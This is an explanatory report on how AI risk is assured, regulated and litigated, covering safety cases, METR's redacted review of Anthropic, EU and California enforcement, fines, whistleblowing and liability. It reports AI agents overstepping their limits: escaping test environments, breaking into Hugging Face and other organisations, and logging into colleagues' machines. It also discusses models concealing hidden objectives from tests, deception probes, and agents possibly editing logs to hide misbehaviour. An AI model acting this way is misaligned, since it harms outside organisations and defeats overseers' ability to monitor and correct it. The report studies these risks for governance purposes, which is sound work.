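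### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method. They mainly object that developers usually write the case after building the model, and then argue that the model is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. No one would accept this for an aircraft engine. Engineers do test engines by firing birds into them, but the safety case also depends on years of design decisions that made failure less likely.

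Feakins and colleagues argue that in a proper safety case, an AI developer would start by identifying hazards and would record what it did about them at every stage. It might leave material on biological weapons out of the training data, or reject a model design that improves performance but makes the reasoning harder to read. The case would continue through release until the developer retired the model. They also object to splitting this work into separate documents, such as a safety case for the first phase of training alone, because decisions in one phase affect the risks in another.

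The criticism is sound, and OpenAI's guidelines on training address part of it, but the comparison with engines has limits. An engineer can calculate much of how a fan blade will behave from its shape and material, but a developer who filters the training data still has to test the finished model to find out what it knows. Evidence from development would strengthen a safety case for AI, though the case would still depend heavily on testing.

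Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read one alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Yet the opposing cases that Barrett and colleagues wrote against DeepMind's argument served much the same purpose, and helped them find its weaknesses.

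Some AI researchers would rather drop safety cases. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides want much the same work from developers, but they disagree about whether asking for an argument that the system is safe improves that work or distorts it.

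### Do the laws assume more than tests can show?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural tests, which examine only what a model does, can show that it has a capability or measure how biased it is, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that has none.

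The formula for weighing evidence gives the same answer. If a clean record is equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden objective, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and its logarithm, which measures the weight of the evidence, is zero. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective before the tests should still think so afterwards, whether the developer ran 100 trials or 30 million. In practice, a model might occasionally reveal a hidden objective, which would give long testing some value, but it would be hard to know how much.

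Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and policies, including SB 53, the AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. They conclude that such documents increasingly presume evidence about properties like hidden objectives and loss of control, and that independent testers generally lack the access to check these properties. They call an assurance claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

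The title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper overstates what the law requires. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly allow for this by distinguishing what satisfies a statute from what an outsider can verify. Officials and customers could mistake a company's compliance for proof of a stronger claim than its tests can support.

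### What can developers still argue?

The most practical reply to these objections is to make a narrower claim. If the provider of the triage tool builds it on a general-purpose model, it can cut the tool off from the internet, limit its output to an ordering of patients, and keep the fixed rule that moves anyone with dangerous vital signs to the top. It then doesn't have to show that the model could never help someone attack a power station. To test the claim that the tool leaves no more than 1 urgent adult in 200 in the bottom half of the queue, the provider needs hundreds or thousands of test patients, not millions. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for such limited claims.

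A narrow safety case holds only within its scope, so if the developer replaces the model, the provider must test the tool again. Several narrow cases can also leave gaps between them. Barrett and colleagues noticed that DeepMind's safety framework assesses human misuse separately from model misalignment, so it does not cover a harm that involves both. The company that sells the general-purpose model also remains responsible for uses that no product's safety case covers.

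Staged release improves the evidence because the trials come from real work. A developer might first give a model to its own staff, then to a few customers, and then to everyone. If monitors detect no failures in 30,000 real tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is again 1 in 10,000, but only if they would have caught every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 5,000. The method suits modest, reversible failures. It offers little protection against a catastrophe, because the first failure may be the catastrophe itself.

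Staff use has already revealed problems that earlier tests missed. In July 2026 OpenAI described replaying, with new monitoring, a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken actions it should not have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. The exercise shows that monitoring can improve after a failure, but a replay can include only the failures that the company already knows about.

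With access to a model's internals, testers might eventually be able to answer the objection about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu want independent testers to use linear probes, simple programs that check the numbers a model computes for signs of behaviour such as deception. They also propose comparing a model before and after training, and changing its internal values to see which ones cause a given behaviour. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

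Those figures are impressive, but the probe is less useful when deception is rare. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe finds at least 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. A developer could use the alarms to choose which responses to examine more closely, but could not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a response is honest. Researchers also need examples of deception to train the probe, and a more capable model may deceive in ways that those examples don't cover. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

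Interpretability will not mature into independent evidence unless outsiders can examine the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which would help with several obstacles that DeepMind's reviewers faced. But the assessors work under OpenAI's programme, and no law requires the company to continue it.

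## Who checks that AI duties are met, and what can they do about a breach?

For now, AI companies mostly check themselves or invite outside reviewers whose access they control. The European Union's AI Office can demand information, test general-purpose models and fine their providers, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. California can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Neither can enter a laboratory and stop a dangerous test, as a British workplace inspector can stop a dangerous machine.

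### The people who do the checking

| Checker | Independence from the company | Access | Skill | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | None | Full | High | The company |
| An auditor the company hires | Weak, because the company can hire another next year | Whatever the company agrees to | Varies | The company |
| An accredited outside body | Moderate, because an authority can withdraw its approval | What the law prescribes | Varies, with little experience of AI | The company |
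| Government inspectors | Strong, though politicians may influence them | What the law lets them demand | Hard to recruit | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |

Self-assessment is cheap and well informed, but staff can miss their own mistakes for a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological misuse, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. The company deserves credit for admitting this, but no outsider was in a position to find the gap sooner.

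An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also polluted less afterward. Under the White House's September accord, companies hire their own auditors, as the other Gujarat factories did.

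The Gujarat method would be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can put another probe in the same chimney, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is likely to deceive its users. In October, after Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

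Accreditation helps only if the accredited body inspects thoroughly enough. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body under EU law, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV, whose visits it knew about in advance. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of medical devices. But no notified body will visit the provider of a triage tool that only ranks patients, because that provider will assess itself.

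Government inspectors do not depend on companies for business, but they may depend on politicians. The American government tests models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence, because the White House also negotiates with AI companies and has approved at least one major launch. An informal reporting line makes a favourable test result less convincing, even if it does not prove that anyone has changed one. Similarly, few people trusted the American offshore regulator when it also collected the government's income from drilling.

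### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could not publish

METR fits none of these categories. It depends on donations and has no legal powers, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* page reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

That autumn METR examined, without payment, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, a company's capabilities may advance faster than its safety work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

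METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public report had left out details about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of 2, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems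 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

The public statement may still have been true. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But readers could not tell how close the company thought AI alone had come to doubling the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

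Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

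METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future, a risk that a government inspector with a legal right of access would not face.

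Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up its rivals. That concern is serious, since faster rivals could also make the industry less safe, but it doesn't explain why no public authority should see the evidence in confidence. In November, the House of Commons' business and science committee asked about the redactions. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

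Some reviews lose less to redaction. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it notes. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. However, these reviewers had less to reveal because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and other reviews may likewise go unredacted just because the reviewers saw little.

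Outside reviewers can also find faults in reasoning, which a company cannot easily redact. In May METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In October METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

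Companies have some reason to limit what reviewers take away. METR, one such reviewer, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Powers, from a letter to a prison sentence

A regulator's powers usually range from asking questions to closing a business. The table compares the powers that apply to AI models with those of British nuclear and workplace inspectors.

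| Power | EU: general-purpose models | California: large frontier developers | Britain: nuclear and workplace inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The AI Office | The attorney general, by subpoena under older laws | Yes, including answers from individual staff |
| Examine the system | The AI Office can test the model | Nobody under SB 53 | Yes, by entering the site |
| Order a correction | The Commission | Nobody under SB 53 | Yes |
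| Restrict or recall | The Commission, on the EU market | Nobody under SB 53 | Yes, by prohibiting the activity |
| Fine | The Commission: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A court, if the attorney general sues: $1 million per violation | A criminal court, without limit |
| Take away a licence | No licence exists | No licence exists | The nuclear regulator only |
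| Prosecute | No | Not under SB 53 | Yes, with up to two years in prison for individuals |

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if it cannot tell from documents whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through its ordinary interface, or to its source code. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters.

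National authorities will police most high-risk systems, including the triage tool, once those duties begin in December 2027. They will have some powers over AI systems that the AI Office lacks over models, such as inspecting a company's premises unannounced. The usual maximum fine is also 3% of turnover or €15 million, but for a small firm it is the lower of the two. A triage company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

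The only sanction in California's SB 53 is a penalty, which a large developer risks if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the maximum depends on how serious the violation is. The attorney general can also use older laws, as in the November case against OpenAI, but those laws were not written for AI testing.

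A British workplace inspector can enter a factory at any reasonable time, question the staff and issue a prohibition notice if an activity risks serious injury. The notice can take effect at once and stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. An AI regulator with these powers could have gone to OpenAI after the June alarm, read the agents' messages and stopped the hacking tests that afternoon, but only if someone had told it about the alarm.

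### The EU's first four months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says supervision was very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

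Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked them how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

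By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control over the summer, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November, according to Uuk, the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

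Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings were in preparation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could contest this, because the Act exempts research.

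Four months is fairly quick for a regulator to go from gaining a new power to a possible formal case. It is harder to tell whether the AI Office can check the answers it gets. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and others complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

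*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so 36 people who did nothing else could complete around 60 assessments of that size in a year, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But METR answered one main question at one company, with that company's help. The AI Office must also read replies from dozens of firms, prepare cases that can withstand a court challenge, and keep track of models that change every few months. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, which adds expertise but means that the regulator and the companies rely on the same small group of specialists.

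### Are the fines large enough?

A company that cared only about money would break a rule if the gain exceeded the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine.

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to finish an evaluation before each release, but finishing it would delay a launch by a week and cost 5% of that week's sales. In its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. For a company of that size, the delay would cost about $65 million.

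| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $65 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Even 100% is not enough |
| EU, 3% of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion) | $2.04 billion | 11 days | About 3% |
| EU, 3% of a year's sales at the rate of a year earlier ($5.6 billion) | $168 million | 22 hours | About 39% |

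Under SB 53, the delay would be cheaper for the developer only if it expected at least 65 separate violations, each detected and fined at the maximum. The statute does not count each day of a continuing breach as a new violation. New York's maximum fine for a repeat offence, $3 million, equals about 23 minutes of the developer's sales.

The European maximum is far larger because it rises with the company's turnover, though with a delay. The Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, presumably the year before the decision, as in EU competition cases. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, so a fine in 2026 would have had a much lower maximum than one in 2027 for the same conduct. Long investigations are usually a weakness, but here they would raise the maximum fine as long as sales keep growing.

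Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected to pay a tenth of the $2.04 billion maximum, the chance of detection would have to be about 32% to deter a breach, which seems optimistic for a laboratory that no inspector visits.

The calculation leaves out other deterrents. A public finding of dishonesty could drive away customers such as hospitals and banks, injured people might sue, and many engineers would refuse to skip a safety test for any sum. These may deter a company more than a $1 million penalty does, but they mostly depend on someone discovering the breach, so a low chance of detection weakens them too.

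### Fines or the power to stop a system?

An order to stop protects people while the danger lasts, whereas a fine comes after the event, often years later. The order also costs the company more each day until it fixes the problem. If a quarter of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, a week off the European market would cost it about $320 million, and the regulator would not have to prove intent or calculate a penalty. No fine can be large enough for a catastrophe that could cost more than the company is worth, so the only useful thing a regulator can do is help prevent it.

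Withdrawing a model also harms its customers. If the Commission withdrew the general-purpose model behind the triage tool, emergency departments across Europe would immediately lose the tool, and some patients might wait longer. Companies know that officials are aware of this. Even the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX, though it had all the legal power it needed. A mistaken order could also cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason to make appeals fast.

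Narrow orders are easier to use. A British inspector can prohibit one machine without closing the factory, and an AI regulator could suspend one kind of test, or cut a model off from the internet, while customers kept using it. The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall models is poorly suited to such orders because it concerns models on the market, and a research model that nobody can buy has no sales to suspend. The Commission could try to use its power to demand that the provider of a research model reduce a serious risk, but the provider would probably argue that the Act does not cover the model.

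California cannot order even a narrow halt under SB 53. The law's penalty works best for breaches that documents can prove, such as a missing framework or a late report.

### Whistleblowers, and why strict rules can produce silence

Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than raising the fine. If the AI Office normally found 3% of hidden breaches and a whistleblower channel raised that to 10%, the expected penalty at the $2.04 billion maximum would rise from about $61 million to $204 million. The office would not need to hire any inspectors, but it would need people who could judge which tips were true.

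EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since August 2026. It covers workers, contractors and former staff, whereas California's SB 53 protects only employees who work on critical safety risks. But the laboratories with the most to report are in California, and it is doubtful how far an EU directive protects an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

A duty to report incidents can lead companies to hide them if reporting costs more than hiding. Suppose a company that reports an incident always pays $10 million, while one that hides it has a 5% chance of paying $100 million. Hiding costs $5 million on average, half as much as reporting. The legislature can fix this by cutting the fine for reported incidents to below $5 million or by raising the fine for concealment above $200 million. Doing some of both is safer because nobody knows the true chance of detection.

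Since the 1970s, American aviation has treated pilots leniently when they report their own mistakes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it within ten days to NASA, the space agency, which removes the names and shares the lesson. The aviation regulator, the FAA, then generally imposes no fine or suspension. The scheme excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate breaches. British workplace law also limits punishment in order to get information. Inspectors can compel an employee to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against that employee.

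SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records, which makes reporting somewhat less embarrassing, but it offers no leniency to a company that reports its own breach. A scheme like NASA's would not suit an attack on another company, but it would suit the early signs at OpenAI, such as the stray messages staff saw in May, because nobody had yet been harmed and other laboratories could have looked for the same behaviour.

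All of these channels depend on somebody inside the company knowing what happened. In October METR warned that AI systems may begin to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. An inspector with every power in the table could still reach the wrong conclusion if an agent had edited the logs.

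## When can courts hold an AI company liable for harm?

Courts can hold an AI company liable if it was careless, if it sold a defective product or, more rarely, if it carried out an unusually dangerous activity. Public authorities can also sue, and often don't need an injured person to do so. In the EU, a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 will make it easier for people hurt by software to win compensation. It will not help businesses or anyone harmed by a model that is still in testing.

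### Proving that a company was careless

In a negligence case, the person suing (the claimant) must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

The provider of a hospital triage tool clearly owes patients a duty, because a bad ranking could foreseeably hurt them. The duty is less clear when a user harms someone else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's claim that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, but they are more willing if the company had a specific warning. The woman says OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action.

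To decide whether a company breached its duty, American courts ask what was reasonable, which may be more than what was usual. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake. In 1947 the same judge, Learned Hand, put the test as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

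B < P × L

Suppose closer monitoring of hacking tests costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 2%. Leaving it out is careless, because the monitoring costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is $4 million a year (8% × $50 million). Under the British ALARP test, a disproportion factor of 3 could require the company to spend up to three times that loss, or $12 million a year.

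Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight because a court can use them to judge what a reasonable developer does. This is plausible, but when a standard is broadly worded, each side's experts can easily disagree about whether the company met it.

Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. If a man with a failing heart dies after an AI tool ranks him near the bottom of a hospital's queue, his family can prove the ranking if the hospital kept its logs. But they also have to show that he would have lived if a doctor had seen him sooner. In England, they would generally get full compensation for his death if prompt treatment would have given him a 60% chance of survival, but nothing if it would have given him a 40% chance. French courts compensate families for the lost chance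 of survival.

This difficulty arises with any delayed treatment, but AI adds to it. The family may suspect that the provider trained the tool on too few heart patients, but it may be impossible to show that this caused the ranking. The provider will probably blame the hospital for understaffing, the hospital will blame the tool, and both may blame the company whose general-purpose model the tool uses. In many countries, a claimant can recover full damages from any one company whose negligence contributed to the death, but must first prove that negligence.

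Employers are automatically liable for harm caused by careless employees, but an autonomous AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. The claimant therefore has to find a human failing in how the company designed, tested or supervised the agent. The company may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that tests agents' ability to hack would struggle to argue that a hack was unforeseeable.

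The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position. American negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Victims can sue under the federal computer crime statute, but only if the access was intentional, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

### Defective products and the new European directive

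In product liability, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but usually not that the maker was careless. Many American states also require the claimant to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, which makes these claims harder to win. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned flaws in its design, but not where it concerned the ideas the app expressed. This preliminary ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

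The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985, and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes four changes that matter for AI:

- **Software is a product**, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside any commercial activity.
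- **A defect can arise after the sale.** A maker could normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It no longer can if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within its control. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.
- **The company must disclose evidence.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
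- **Courts must presume some facts.** They presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of this.

Suppose the man dies in March 2028, and the provider first sold the triage tool that January. His family could get the provider's test results through the court. If the results showed that the provider had skipped testing required by the AI Act, the court would presume the tool was defective. It would not presume this if the tool had gone on sale in November 2027 and was exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, unless the tool had broken another safety rule. The delay to the AI Act therefore also makes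 it harder for some patients to win compensation.

The provider might still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence. The defence could be important for AI because developers often can't explain a model's mistakes, even afterwards. But it does not cover a fault that an ordinary test on elderly patients would have revealed.

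Timing also depends on national parliaments, which have to write the Directive into their own law. If a parliament is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company, but can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or in some cases sue the state for the delay.

The Directive compensates death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The article contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its agent causes. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Directive. A company is also exempt if it never put the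 product on the market or into service, so the Directive probably would not cover OpenAI's research model.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in fault-based cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that much of the argument concerns harm during testing and before sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a European Parliament debate that October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, said the EU already has a full rulebook in that Act. That answer is incomplete, because the Act provides for fines on companies but doesn't give their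 victims a right to compensation.

### Unusually dangerous activities

Someone who demolishes a building with explosives generally has to pay for the damage, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and carry a significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A claimant then has to prove only that the activity caused the harm.

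A hacking test on an advanced model might qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which a company can be strictly liable. Few companies run such tests, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had validated. But the company could answer that better isolation would have removed the danger, so the question would be whether it took reasonable care. Stolen data is also not physical harm. The rule fits triage software even less well, because hospitals use such software every day. Courts have extended the rule cautiously, so people who want strict liability for AI mostly look to legislatures.

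### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and what led up to it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, and relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

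Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says the company broke its internal policies while telling the public that it tested models under strict control. He also describes incidents discovered later, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has not yet had to respond to these allegations with evidence.

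The state can bring either claim without showing that a customer was injured. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without showing such a loss. He has to prove that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. OpenAI's statements count as fraudulent under this law if they were likely to deceive the public, even if nobody relied on them. The state's best evidence may therefore be the gap between what OpenAI published about its safeguards and what its staff knew.

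The nuisance claim looks harder to win. California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a considerable number of people, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. The known damage fell on a limited number of organisations, so the state must argue that the testing endangers anyone with a computer online. OpenAI can reply that it has since removed live internet access from frontier training, which leaves less for a court to stop. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker, partly because it thought nuisance law should not apply to the sale of lawful products. Bonta's claim is more about dangerous tests than products, so that objection is weaker here.

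Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders to end the practices and the nuisance, restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The penalty could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts. If each of 80 escapes were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation when setting penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

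The orders probably matter more than the money, because a judge who ruled for the state could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps may persuade a judge to order less extensive changes. His point about other laboratories is weaker, since the tugboat case shows that a whole industry can fall short.

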